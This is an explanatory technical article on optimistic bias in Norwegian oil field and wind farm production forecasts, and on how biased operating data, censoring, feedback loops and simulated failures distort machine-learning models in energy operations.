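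Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields between 1995 and 2017. Bratvold and colleagues had usable oil forecasts for 56 and usable ranges for 32. They compared forecast and actual total production over the first four calendar years. They chose this period because early production matters most to a project's value and because companies often invest more in a field later, which makes the original forecast obsolete. Periods of two to seven years gave similar results. They also aligned each field's forecast with its actual first year of production, so that a late start would not count as a production shortfall.

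Of the 32 fields, 27 (84%) produced less than their mean forecast and 19 (59%) produced less than P10, the level that only 10% should have fallen below. Ten fields (31%) fell between P10 and P90, a range meant to hold 80%. The other three (about 10%) exceeded P90, which is the expected share, so the error was all at the low end of the ranges. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of their mean forecast.

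Aligning the forecast and actual start dates makes the companies' forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out delays. Projects started 202 days late on average, and 69% missed their schedule. In a larger sample, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, measured the combined effect of late starts and low production by discounting the first four years of production at 8.5% a year. Fields delivered 76% of their forecast discounted volume when the start dates were aligned and 69% when they were not. Late starts caused a little under a quarter of the shortfall, and low production after the start caused the rest.

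### Do the figures hold up?

The 2020 study's weakest point is that it is unclear what probabilities the reported estimates represented. Norway's early guidelines asked for a low and a high estimate without fixing their probabilities, so a company's "low" in 1998 might have been a P20. In that case, 20% of its fields should have fallen below it, still far less than the 59% observed.

Bratvold and colleagues also used the mean forecast in place of P50. In their fitted distributions, the mean was slightly higher than the median, by about 7% of a standard deviation on average, so around 53% of outcomes should have fallen below it. If fields were independent, the probability of 27 or more out of 32 outcomes falling below such a forecast would be about 1 in 5,000, so the optimism is very unlikely to be due to chance.

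The figures for the ranges are less reliable because of how Bratvold and colleagues combined the years. They fitted a distribution to each year's forecast, then summed the means and the variances to get a distribution for the four-year total. Summing the means is always valid, but summing the variances is valid only if the errors in different years are independent. They tend not to be, because a reservoir that turns out smaller than expected will tend to produce less than forecast every year.

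Suppose the forecast for each of four years has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the years are independent, the four-year total has a standard deviation of √(4 × 20²), or 40, and a P10 to P90 range of 349 to 451. If the years are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 4 × 20, or 80, and the range is 297 to 503. A field that produces a total of 320 falls below P10 in the first case but inside the range in the second.

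A check in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) indicates that the companies meant something closer to fully dependent years than to independent ones. Some companies had reported ranges both for each year and for the running total. In about 80% of these cases, the yearly profiles added up to the total, which is correct only when the years move together completely. The companies may have picked one pessimistic and one optimistic simulation run to serve as P10 and P90. Either way, treating the years as independent made most of the ranges narrower than the companies had stated.

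The appendix of the 2020 study raises a further problem. It fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of production follows a bell curve. Two numbers are enough to fix such a curve, but the companies report three: P10, the mean and P90. Bratvold and colleagues used the mean m and the P10 value z, which give the spread σ of the logarithm:

σ = −1.28 + √(1.28² + 2 ln(m/z))

The algebra is correct, and P10 and the mean always give exactly one solution if P10 is below the mean, whereas the mean and P90 can give two or none. But the fit doesn't use the P90 that the company reported. With a P10 of 80 and a mean of 100, the fitted P90 is 122 whether the company reported 110 or 130. The finding that 10% of fields exceeded P90 therefore uses a P90 that the researchers calculated.

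Nesvold and Bratvold avoided both problems in their two 2022 papers by using the reported ranges for total production. They also recovered forecasts that the earlier study had discarded because of misprints, and added newer fields. Their sample has 71 fields, 66 of which had four years of production. In the 12 cases where they could compare the regulator's figures with a company's internal plan, the two were almost identical, so companies seem to have based their decisions on these forecasts.

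| Share of fields after four years | Calibrated forecasts | Bratvold and colleagues, 32 fields | Nesvold and Bratvold, 66 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the mean forecast | About 50% | 84% | Almost 70% |
| Below P10 | 10% | 59% | About 40% |
| Inside P10 to P90 | 80% | 31% | About 50% |
| Above P90 | 10% | 10% | About 10% |

The last figure in the table is what remains after subtracting the two above it. The share below the mean also fell, and the method of adding variances can't have affected it, so part of the improvement must come from the different sample. The forecasts are still biased and overconfident under the better method, but 59% and 31% overstate these faults. A fair summary is that production over the first four years averaged about 80% of the mean forecast and that the ranges contained about half of the outcomes.

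After two years, almost 60% of the fields were below P10 and about 25% were inside the range, which leaves about 15% above P90. After four years, all the errors were on the low side. Nesvold and Bratvold add that more fields might have exceeded P90 if they had had the capacity. Companies size their pipes and processing equipment to match the forecast, so a field that could produce more than expected may have no room for the extra oil.

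Average production catches up with the forecast after about ten years, but by then the companies have abandoned some of the disappointing fields and spent heavily on the others. The fields still producing are therefore no longer the projects originally forecast.

### Two decades without improvement

Bratvold and colleagues found that production forecasts did not improve even as the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600% between 1995 and 2017. Their smoothed curve of field results by approval year goes from a shortfall of about 51% for 1996 to a 7% excess for 2008 and back to a 51% shortfall for 2017. The share of fields that fell inside their forecast ranges was below 80% in every approval year and showed a flat or slightly downward trend.

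The end of that curve is unreliable because fields approved in 2015, 2016 and 2017 had only three, two and one years of production to compare, and forecasts are worst in the earliest years. In the follow-up, Nesvold and Bratvold used four full years for every field and still found a worsening trend.

Bratvold and colleagues contrast petroleum forecasting with weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as accurate as five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within days and record how accurate they were, whereas petroleum engineers wait years for the first oil and have often changed jobs by then. Bratvold and colleagues consider tracking forecast accuracy the essential first step, before improving the models.

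### Optimism, strategy or selection

Researchers offer three explanations for forecasts that are too high. One is honest optimism. People who plan a project tend to think through its steps and neglect how similar projects went, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. If a development needs ten wells and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are on time is only 35%. A forecast that assumes they all will be is therefore usually too high, even though the assumption is reasonable for any one well.

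Another explanation is strategic overstatement. Petutschnig (2019) points out in *An analysis of the petroleum industry's inability to deliver on early production* that projects inside an oil company compete for money, and a higher production forecast makes approval more likely. Bratvold and colleagues discuss both explanations. Bratvold later told the consultancy Ryder Scott that their study had not ranked the two, though it had suggested that incentives might be significant.

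Bratvold and colleagues do reject bad luck as an explanation. If the errors were random, they argue, the average error would be close to zero. They take this argument from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns in large projects. The argument is incomplete because random errors average zero over all the projects that a company considers but not over the ones it approves, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*. Projects whose estimates happen to be too optimistic look better, so companies are more likely to approve them.

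Suppose the true values of candidate projects average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Engineers estimate each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 20, and they are right on average. The value to expect from a given estimate is:

expected value = average + V / (V + E) × (estimate − average)

V is the variance of the true values, here 10² = 100, and E is the variance of the errors, 20² = 400. The fraction is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The expected yield of a project estimated at 120 is therefore 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 104. Projects that are really worth 120 are rare, so most estimates of 120 come from projects closer to the average that were overestimated.

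If the company approves every project with an estimate above 120, it accepts about 19% of the candidates. Their estimates average 132 and their true values average 106, so they deliver about 80% of what the engineers forecast. The match with Norway is a coincidence that depends on the numbers chosen for this example, but selection can produce a shortfall of that size even when every engineer is honest and unbiased.

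Selection can make even correct ranges look overconfident. In this example, a correct P10 to P90 range extends about 26 either side of the estimate and contains 80% of outcomes across all candidates. Among approved projects, about 47% of outcomes fall below P10 and almost none exceed P90.

The test from the start of the section separates selection from real overconfidence. In the example, subtracting the average shortfall of 26 from every approved forecast puts about 96% of the outcomes inside the ranges, because the ranges were never too narrow. When Nesvold and Bratvold shifted the Norwegian forecasts down in the same way, the share of outcomes inside the ranges barely changed, because about as many moved out at the top as moved in from below P10. Selection may explain much of the Norwegian bias, but not why the ranges are so narrow.

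Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large selection bias could be, using 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to benefits about 15% below forecast and cost overruns of a similar size. Stricter selection increased the bias. When they selected only a tenth of the projects and raised the standard deviation to 40%, the forecasts overstated benefits by almost 30%.

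They also prove that selecting projects on noisy estimates is still worthwhile, because the chosen projects are on average better than the rest. Their results show that a one-sided record does not prove deception, but they acknowledge that the results do not rule it out. The strength of the selection effect in Norway depends on how many possible developments the companies rejected and how noisy their estimates were, and the regulator's record of approved fields contains neither.

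In the 2020 study, the best evidence that forecasts were strategically overstated is a link with the oil price. Forecasts were more optimistic when the price had been low. The price in the same year explained about 5% of the variation in the smoothed curve, while the price three years earlier explained 57%. Bratvold and colleagues suggest that low prices make projects unprofitable on paper, which tempts teams to promise more oil.

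This evidence is weak. Two smooth curves over about 20 years often correlate by chance, and the researchers tried four lags. Selection would produce the same pattern without any deceit, because a project needs more production to look profitable when the price is low, and Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a higher threshold for approval increases the bias. Nesvold and Bratvold found that, for individual fields, the annual average price from two years before approval did not help predict which forecasts would be too high.

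### Can field features explain the bias?

Engineers usually blame a missed forecast on some feature of the field, such as complicated geology or too few appraisal wells. If these explanations were right, a company could tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Nesvold and Bratvold collected 16 features for each field in their sample, including size, water depth, reservoir quality and complexity, recovery method, the number of appraisal wells, the year of approval and the oil price.

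They then trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict from these features which fields would fall below P10, which forecasts would be poor in general, and how much of its forecast each field would deliver. On fields left out of training, all the models did worse than always predicting the average.

When the features were tested one at a time, only reservoir quality stood out, with p-values near 0.01. With 16 unrelated features, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will have a p-value that low by luck. The regulator also updates its descriptions of reservoir quality as a field produces, so the ratings include some hindsight.

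With only 66 fields, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it makes a strong one unlikely. It also undermines the idea that a few difficult fields cause the problem. It can't settle the dispute over whether the forecasts reflect honest optimism or strategy, because the data don't show who made each forecast or what they stood to gain. The forecasters' own confidence may not predict accuracy either. In an international study from 2011, which Nesvold and Bratvold discuss, project teams rated 75% of their forecasts as good or excellent, and those fields missed their targets just as badly as the others.

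### Correcting forecasts with past results

Even when nobody can tell which forecasts are too high, a company can correct all of them by the usual error. Reference-class forecasting applies this idea by predicting a project's outcome from the results of comparable past projects. Nesvold and Bratvold tested three versions of this method in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*.

The simplest one hardly uses the company's forecast. It averages the production curves of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields into a typical shape, giving more weight to fields similar in size to the new one. It then stretches that shape to fit the new field's expected lifetime and total volume. The result is the mean forecast, and multiplying it by 0.4 and 1.6 gives P10 and P90. Nesvold and Bratvold call this a "zero-skill" forecast, although the total volume still comes from the company's engineers.

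Another version multiplies the company's mean forecast by three factors to get a new P10, mean and P90. The last version multiplies each of the company's three numbers by a separate factor. The table applies the factors for four-year production to a made-up forecast.

| | P10 | Mean | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Correction from the mean only (× 0.311, 0.793, 1.131) | 31 | 79 | 113 |
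| Correction of all three numbers (× 0.424, 0.793, 0.993) | 34 | 79 | 119 |

The correction lowers the mean by a fifth and P10 by more than half, but hardly changes P90. The companies' forecasts for the first four years were thus reasonable about how well things could go but greatly underestimated how poorly they could go.

Nesvold and Bratvold tested all three methods on fields they had not used to set the factors, and all three removed most of the bias and overconfidence. The companies' original forecasts scored worse than the zero-skill forecast in every year, while the two corrections scored only slightly better than it. Correcting all three numbers was no better than using the mean alone, so the companies' P10 and P90 added almost no useful information.

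That test mixed old and new fields, but a company has to apply past results to future projects. In a more realistic test, Nesvold and Bratvold derived the factors from fields that started production up to 2013 and applied them to fields that started from 2014 to 2020. The corrected forecasts were better than the originals but still clearly too high, and too many fields fell below the corrected P10. The companies had become more optimistic, so a correction based on their older forecasts was too small. When the fields were split by size instead, factors from small fields worked well on large ones, apart from an error of about 10% in the second and third years.

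Petutschnig, a co-author of the 2020 study, tried a more flexible correction in a thesis on the same Norwegian data. The correction treats past results as a starting belief and the company's forecast as noisy evidence, much like the formula that turned 120 into 104. On average, the new forecasts had a lower mean and a wider range. Combining two sources of information normally narrows the range, but here it widened because the companies had claimed far more precision than their record supported.

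Any such correction also changes teams' incentives. If a company announces that it will cut every forecast by 20%, a team that wants its project approved can add 25% beforehand. Eliasson and Fosgerau also note that cutting every project's forecast by the same percentage leaves the projects' ranking unchanged. A uniform cut makes the total budget more realistic, but corrections change which projects a company picks only if forecasts for some types of project are known to be more optimistic than for others.

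### Wind farms

Wind farm developers also forecast production before they build, and lenders rely on those forecasts. The evidence that these forecasts are improving is mixed. Lee and Fields (2021), in *An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties*, gathered 63 published estimates of the average error and found that overprediction had shrunk towards zero over time. Errors at individual farms still varied widely around the average, with a typical standard deviation of 6.6%.

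The trend Lee and Fields found describes the best results that the industry chose to publish. Many of the estimates came from conference presentations and company reports in which firms described improvements to their own methods. When a study gave several errors for the same year, Lee and Fields kept the one closest to zero, reasoning that it represented the state of the art.

Newer work based on owners' records is less encouraging. Hammond and Simley (2026), in *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production*, compared monthly production data for 94 wind plants in six countries with the forecasts consultants had made before construction. A few calm years can make a good forecast look bad, so Hammond and Simley used long-term weather data to estimate what each plant would produce in typical wind. They also accounted for periods when grid operators had ordered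 a plant to cut its output.

The forecasts were 6.6% to 7.4% too high on average, slightly worse than the 5.5% to 6.7% in a similar study from 2018. Plants that opened after 2010, when the industry revised its methods, came a little closer to their forecasts than older ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No consultant's forecasts were reliably better than the others'.

The ranges were also too narrow. For long-term production, the consultants stated an average uncertainty of 7.5% (one standard deviation), while the actual errors had a standard deviation of 11.4% to 13.1%. The wind industry, like DNV, calls the low value P90, meaning that production should fall below it 10% of the time. Hammond and Simley estimate that long-term production fell below it 32% to 35% of the time. For one-year forecasts, the figure was 23% to 25%.

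Some of this error is not the forecasters' fault. New wind farms upwind of an existing one take energy out of the wind, and a consultant may have been unable to foresee them. Selection probably contributes too, since developers build where the estimates look best and nobody observes the output of a wind farm that was never built. Hammond and Simley removed five plants whose production hardly followed the weather data, and these were their most extreme outliers, so the true spread of errors may be even larger.

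The wind bias is about a third the size of the Norwegian oil bias. One likely reason is that developers can measure the wind at a site before they build, whereas engineers infer the properties of a whole reservoir from a few wells.

UL Solutions (2024), a company that produces such forecasts, reports a much better result, with an average bias of 0% and a standard deviation of 2.8% for 30 offshore wind projects. This was a backcast, a test of a forecasting method on projects already operating. The company chose the method, ran the test and had an interest in the outcome, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison with forecasts that consultants delivered before construction.

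## How training data become biased

A data-driven model in a digital twin can also become biased by learning from misleading operating records. Data are biased if they differ systematically from the conditions or outcomes that the model is meant to represent. Biased data and biased forecasts often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose a well's pressure gauge always reads 2 bar too high. The records are biased, but a neural network trained on them to estimate flow learns which flow goes with each false reading. Its estimates can be right on average as long as the gauge's error stays the same. They become biased when a technician installs an accurate gauge, because the network was trained on readings that were 2 bar too high.

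Accurate data can also lead to biased forecasts. Suppose a compressor loses no running time on nine days out of ten and ten hours on the other, an average of one hour a day, and nothing in the data distinguishes the bad days in advance. A model trained to minimise the average absolute error will forecast zero for every day, because the median minimises that error and the median here is zero. Over 100 days, the model will miss about 100 hours of lost running time.

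### Five kinds of bias

DNV's review for Havtil, the Norwegian authority for offshore safety, lists five kinds of bias (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024, *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*). The table shows them with an example of each from energy operations.

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some conditions appear too often or too rarely | Thousands of hours of normal pumping and three failures |
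| Measurement | Instruments or collection methods give wrong values | A flow meter that reads 5% low |
| Historical | Records carry past practices or mistakes into the model | A wind farm's output in hours when it had orders to produce less |
| Feedback loop | The model's output changes the data it later learns from | Crews replace the pumps that a model flags, so those pumps never fail |
| Inductive | The learning method makes an unsuitable assumption | A model that assumes flow is proportional to valve opening |

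Inductive bias comes from the learning method, not the data. Every method needs some assumptions, because many different functions fit the same records. Markussen and colleagues recommend using domain knowledge to counteract this bias, but domain knowledge is also an assumption and helps only if it is right. The valve curve in the simulated choke model, for example, was wrong.

Training data can contain historical bias even when every instrument is accurate. If a wind farm at full power is ordered to halve its output, which is called curtailment, the meter correctly records half of what the wind could have provided. A model trained on those hours will underestimate the power available from the wind, although the same records would suit a forecast of the power that reaches the grid if curtailment practices stay the same.

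For *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026), researchers removed curtailed hours from the training data of Belgian offshore wind farms. They had no information on curtailments ordered by the companies that balance the farms' supply and demand, so they grouped the hours by wind speed and dropped any with output below the group's 5th percentile. A cut-off at the 1st percentile would have removed about 0.5% of the data, and one at the 10th about 7%. Any such cut-off is partly a guess and can also delete hours when turbines produced little because of a fault, which would push the forecasts upwards.

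Germany's national data have the same gap. Curtailment in response to market prices "is recorded in no statistic", according to *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (2026), and even the hourly generation figures are grid operators' extrapolations from a sample of plants.

### Few failures to learn from

Markussen and colleagues point out that operators usually have plenty of data on normal running and very little on the faults they want to predict. For example, *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company. The dataset has 1,119 real sensor recordings from 42 offshore wells, made between 2011 and 2023 and labelled by experts. Only four of them show a sudden rise in the share of water, and only six show a rapid blockage of the production choke.

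With so few events, a model can look accurate without detecting any of them. If 5 of 1,000 recordings contain a failure, a model that labels every recording "normal" is right 99.5% of the time. Even detecting all the rare events is only weak evidence that a model is reliable. A detector that catches only half of all sudden rises in water still has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four in the dataset.

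Failures can also be too common in a dataset. Petrobras built its collection to study undesirable events, so they appear in 525 of the 1,119 real recordings, or 47%. A model that used this percentage as the normal frequency would predict such events far too often in an ordinary well.

Training data can also lack startups and shutdowns. In the plant records used in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), 96.4% of the labelled segments are steady operation, and none are startup, shutdown or trouble. Havtil warns that weaknesses in training data could cause a model to miss rare or unusual circumstances.

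Developers can do without failure data by training a model only on data from healthy operation and treating large deviations as possible faults. This approach still needs representative healthy data, which a new turbine doesn't have. Jonas and Meyer (2025) trained a network to make sensor data from a turbine with little history resemble data from an established one, so that the established turbine's model could check both. They report significantly better fault detection in field data from seven substantially different turbines. The method assumes that the conversion preserves signs of a fault.

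### Sensors that drift or saturate

A sensor drifts when its own properties change, so it responds differently to the same conditions. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes the change as non-linear and unpredictable, which makes it hard to correct between maintenance visits.

Drift harms a data-driven model more than a constant error does. Suppose a well's true pressure and flow stay the same all year while its pressure gauge reading drifts up by 2 bar. A model trained on that year's data learns that an extra 2 bar does not change the flow. When the true pressure later rises by 2 bar, the model will not predict the increase in flow.

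A saturated sensor gives the same reading for every value above the top of its range. Suppose a vibration sensor can't read above 10 millimetres per second, and three pumps vibrate at 12, 16 and 20. They will fail in 30, 10 and 2 days, but the sensor records 10 for all three. From that reading alone, a model can do little better than predict the average of 14 days, which is seven times too long for the pump closest to failure.

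The Petrobras dataset includes faulty readings so that developers can build methods that cope with them. Vargas and colleagues count 9.77% of the variables across all 2,228 recordings as frozen, meaning stuck at one value. About half of the recordings are simulated or drawn by hand and have no frozen variables, so the share in the real recordings is about a fifth. Some of these frozen readings may be correct, since a valve that stays open also gives a constant reading.

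Nesland and colleagues measured how much bad records harm a virtual flow meter. They generated 311 training points for ten simulated wells and made between about 30% and 60% of each well's points abnormal. Some of these imitated faulty instruments, such as drifting or stuck sensors, and others imitated real problems in the well, such as wax, mineral deposits or hydrates (ice-like plugs of water and gas). They then tuned a simple physics-based model to each well and tested it on 500 points from normal operation.

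| Training data | Average error | Estimates within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 12.5% | 51% |
| After the statistical filter with the lowest average error | 9.4% | About 66% |
| After a language model checked the sensor readings | 7.1% | 84% |
| After a language model checked readings and operators' comments | 5.4% | 87% |
| All abnormal points removed | 4.1% | 90% |

Bad training data tripled the average error. The comments helped because a well with a known problem can still produce ordinary-looking readings. They couldn't flag every abnormal point, because the researchers left 44.6% of those points without a comment to imitate faults that nobody logs.

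These figures come from simulated wells with a high share of bad data, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of sensor faults from that of abnormal flow. Two of the four researchers also work for a company that develops related software. The test covered only normal operation, which suits a flow meter. The same filter would damage the training data for a hydrate detector by deleting the examples of hydrates.

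### Failures that maintenance prevented

Maintenance that prevents failures also keeps them out of the training data. Suppose 20 machines vibrate strongly, and all of them would fail within a month if they were not replaced. Engineers replace 15 in time and the other five fail. A model that counts the replaced machines as survivors will estimate a 25% failure rate for strongly vibrating machines, when the rate without replacement is 100%.

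The 25% is correct for machines under the existing maintenance, but not for machines that engineers leave alone. If a manager stops the early replacements because of this figure, 20 machines will fail instead of 5.

The obvious corrections work only in some cases. The table compares three ways of treating the 15 replaced machines. The first column of results shows the example above. In the other two, only 12 of the 20 machines would have failed, so the true rate is 60%.

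| Treatment of the replaced machines | All 20 would fail | 12 would fail, engineers choose at random | 12 would fail, engineers choose the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as survivors | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Leave them out | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Count them as failures | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True failure rate | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Leaving out the machines that engineers choose gives the right answer if they choose at random among those that vibrate strongly. It fails completely if they can tell which machines are about to break, perhaps from a noise that no sensor records, because then only the healthy ones remain in the data.

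The error can also make machines look less durable than they are. Statisticians call a lifetime censored if observation ends before the machine fails. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains that long lifetimes are more likely to be censored, so a company that uses only completed lifetimes will underestimate how long its machines last and replace them too often. If five pumps would last 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years and the company replaces any still running after five, only the first two lifetimes are completed, and they average 3 years instead of the true average of 6.

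Repairs also bias training data. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) gives the example of a machine that fails some time after a repair. The time from a sensor reading before the repair to the failure includes the extra life from the repair, so it is a misleading measure of the machine's condition when the reading was taken.

Maintenance logs can also misstate the type of work done. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 16,316 records from 31 onshore wind farms with 280 turbines, covering 9.2 years. All the records were labelled "corrective" or "predictive". Based on the technicians' notes, the model reclassified 24.5% of them, mostly from corrective work to preventive servicing, inspections or resets.

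That percentage overstates mislabelling. Malyi checked 800 records against the notes and approved only 113 of 174 changes to another named type and 4 of 22 changes to "other". By this check, about 15% of the sample had a wrong original label. This figure depends on one reviewer and on the study's own definitions, which the technicians may not have shared. Still, a model that treated every corrective record as a failure would count some routine servicing as breakdowns. Malyi and colleagues could not detect failures that crews had filed as preventive work, because they started only from records with the other two labels.

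### Advice that changes the data

When crews prevent failures by acting on a model's warnings, the data used to train its next version can become biased. Suppose 20 strongly vibrating machines would fail each year without intervention, and the company replaces such machines whenever the model estimates their risk of failure at 40% or more.

1. In the first year the company has no model, and all 20 machines fail. The model learns a failure rate of 100%.
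2. In the second year crews replace all 20 and none fails. Developers retrain the model on both years and count the replaced machines as survivors, so the estimate falls to 20/40, or 50%.
3. The third year goes the same way, and the estimate falls to 20/60, or 33%.
4. In the fourth year the risk is below the threshold, so the company leaves the machines running and all 20 fail.

Markussen and colleagues warn mainly about loops that reinforce an initial bias. Inspections can create such a loop if they target only the pipes that a model predicts are most corroded. Inspectors will find corrosion in those pipes and miss any in the others, so the new records will seem to confirm the model's predictions.

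*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) mathematically analyses a related problem, in which a lender sees every applicant's details but learns who repays only among those it accepts. Retraining on the accepted applicants alone can therefore optimise the wrong objective. A twin that recommends choke settings has the same problem, because the records never include the flow at settings it advised against. The paper proves that such feedback loops can distort a model but doesn't measure how often they do so in energy operations.

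Operators can reduce this bias by recording what the model advised, what the crew did and why. Developers can then distinguish a pump that kept working from one that the crew replaced. Workshop inspections also fill in some of the missing outcomes by showing whether a removed part would probably have failed soon, for example from a cracked bearing.

### Reweighting and survival models

Reweighting makes rare cases count for more in training. With 990 normal records and 10 failures, a developer can give each failure a weight of 99, so both groups have equal influence. The model then misses fewer failures, but it predicts probabilities as if half of all records were failures. To correct them, the developer divides the odds of failure by 99, which turns a predicted 50% into 1%.

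The method assumes that the ten failures resemble future ones. It adds no information, and it can't help with a kind of failure that has never occurred. Some developers also create new examples by interpolating between recorded failures, but *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (2026) notes that these can fall where failures and normal cases overlap. For example, interpolating halfway between an overheated pump and a vibrating one produces a slightly warm pump with a slight vibration, which may be healthy. Developers have to set test data aside before they interpolate, or near-copies of the test cases will leak into training.

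Survival models use a censored record for what it does prove, namely that the machine lasted at least until its replacement. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the share of machines that survive each period, counting only those still under observation:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of machines running at the start of a period and d is the number that fail during it. Suppose two of ten pumps fail in the first year, crews then replace four of the remaining eight, and one of the last four fails in the second year. The estimated chance of surviving two years is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4), or 60%. Counting the replaced pumps as survivors would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

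The estimate of 60% is right only if the four replaced pumps would have failed at the same rate as the four that stayed. If crews chose the worst four and all of them would have failed in the second year, the true figure is 30%. Replacement on a fixed schedule avoids this problem because it does not depend on a pump's condition, but it leaves no records of how pumps behave beyond the replacement age.

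More elaborate models can adjust for the measurements that influenced the crew's decisions. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) estimates what would happen to the same machine under different maintenance frequencies. These estimates are reliable only if the data include everything that affected both the crew's choice and the machine's chance of failing.

Even with the right method, censoring can greatly increase the amount of data a developer needs. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates this increase for wear that grows with the cube of time, roughly as it does in bearings. Most of the information then comes late in a machine's life. Observing only the first half of that life keeps 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the information, so a developer would need 32 times as many machines to make up for the loss. This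 theoretical result applies to estimating a machine's current condition, and predicting its remaining life may need even more data.

### Simulated failures

Simulation can supply as many failures as a developer wants. In the Petrobras dataset, simulated recordings far outnumber real ones for several events.

| Event | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in the share of water | 4 | 114 |
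| Rapid blockage of the choke | 6 | 215 |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 14 | 81 |
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 |

A model trained on these data learns about choke blockages almost entirely from the simulator. Vargas and colleagues list the simulator's limitations. All the simulations model the same well, contain no noise, and represent a growing hydrate as a valve closing at a steady rate. If real hydrates grow slowly and then block the line suddenly, a detector trained on these simulations may have less time to give a warning than it had in training. Testing it on more simulated hydrates would not reveal this error.

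The lack of noise in the simulated recordings creates another risk. None of them shows a well operating normally throughout, so a model that classifies whole recordings could learn to treat a perfectly smooth signal as a sign of trouble. This shortcut would work on the dataset but be useless on a real well.

Some studies rely heavily on simulators. *A Copula-based variational autoencoder for uncertainty quantification in inverse problems* (2025) identifies damage to a floating wind turbine's mooring lines from simulated faults and assumes that the simulator closely approximates the real response. In *F2GAN* (2025), a study of faults in small power grids, simulator output is "considered as real data", and another model uses it to generate more faults. That model can only copy any errors in the simulator's output. Markussen and colleagues also warn of model collapse, in which repeated training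 on AI-generated data makes the results increasingly alike and eventually useless.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* tested fault detectors on a simulated process and a real plant, and performance on the simulation did not carry over to the plant. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), image classifiers trained on real data recognised hand-picked synthetic examples more reliably than matched real ones. Synthetic failures may therefore be too easy to recognise and leave out the ambiguous cases that matter most for training a detector.

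Synthetic data can nevertheless help when some real data are available to correct them. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on only 10% of the real training images had an F1 score of 0.615. This score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding three human-checked synthetic images for every real one raised it to 0.739. *RealPDEBench* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models of fluid flow and combustion. Training them on simulations first and real measurements afterwards led to lower errors than training on the same real measurements alone.

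### Planned tests and shared records

Planned tests on the asset provide real data from conditions that normal operation rarely covers. Engineers can open a choke in steps while the well flows through a test separator, or run a spare pump at unusual speeds. Because the engineers choose the conditions, the data's coverage does not depend on the crew's habits or the model's earlier advice.

Companies test electrical submersible pumps, which lift oil from inside a well, before installing them. *Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Electrical Submersible Pumps* (2026) uses 6,032 vibration signals from such tests. Even in these tests, some conditions are much more common than others. The approach also assumes that a fault looks the same on a test bench as it does deep in a well, where temperature, pressure and the fluid may differ.

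For cheap equipment with a backup, a company could also leave a few randomly chosen machines running after a warning and watch them closely. In the example with 20 strongly vibrating machines, this would soon show that the true failure rate was 100%. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a safety valve or a well that might blow out. For such rare events, the Petrobras paper *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring* proposes that operators pool their labelled records. Pooling provides more examples of each kind of event, provided that it looks similar in different companies' wells and that their experts label it the same way.

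## When test accuracy overstates field accuracy

Developers estimate how well a model will work in use by testing it on records held back from training, and they can get different but correct scores depending on which records they hold back. Suppose a company has a year of sensor readings from ten wells. If its developers shuffle all the readings and test the model on a random fifth, they measure how well it handles new readings from wells and operating conditions that were in its training data. If they instead hold back every reading from two of the wells, they measure how well it handles a well that was not in its training data.

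Data leakage occurs when a model has access during development to information it would not have in use, which inflates its test score. Some cases are easy to recognise. For example, if the records of failed pumps include a repair date, a model can "predict" failures by checking for that date. Leakage is harder to notice when the training and test records are different rows in a table but come from the same well, machine or recording.

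The same train-test split can be fair for one use of a model and leak information for another. *Do Masked Autoencoders Improve Downhole Prediction?* (2026) pooled short stretches of drilling data from two wells, shuffled them and tested on a random 20%. The result applies to those two wells and doesn't show how the model would perform on a third. *Investigation of Neural Network Methods for Reconstruction and Classification of Texture Images* (2022) found leakage in an earlier test of a model that identifies rock types, then trained the model on 14 wells and tested it on two others. Its accuracy dropped to 50.8%, though with only two test wells, another pair might have given quite a different figure.

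### Why overlapping windows are not independent

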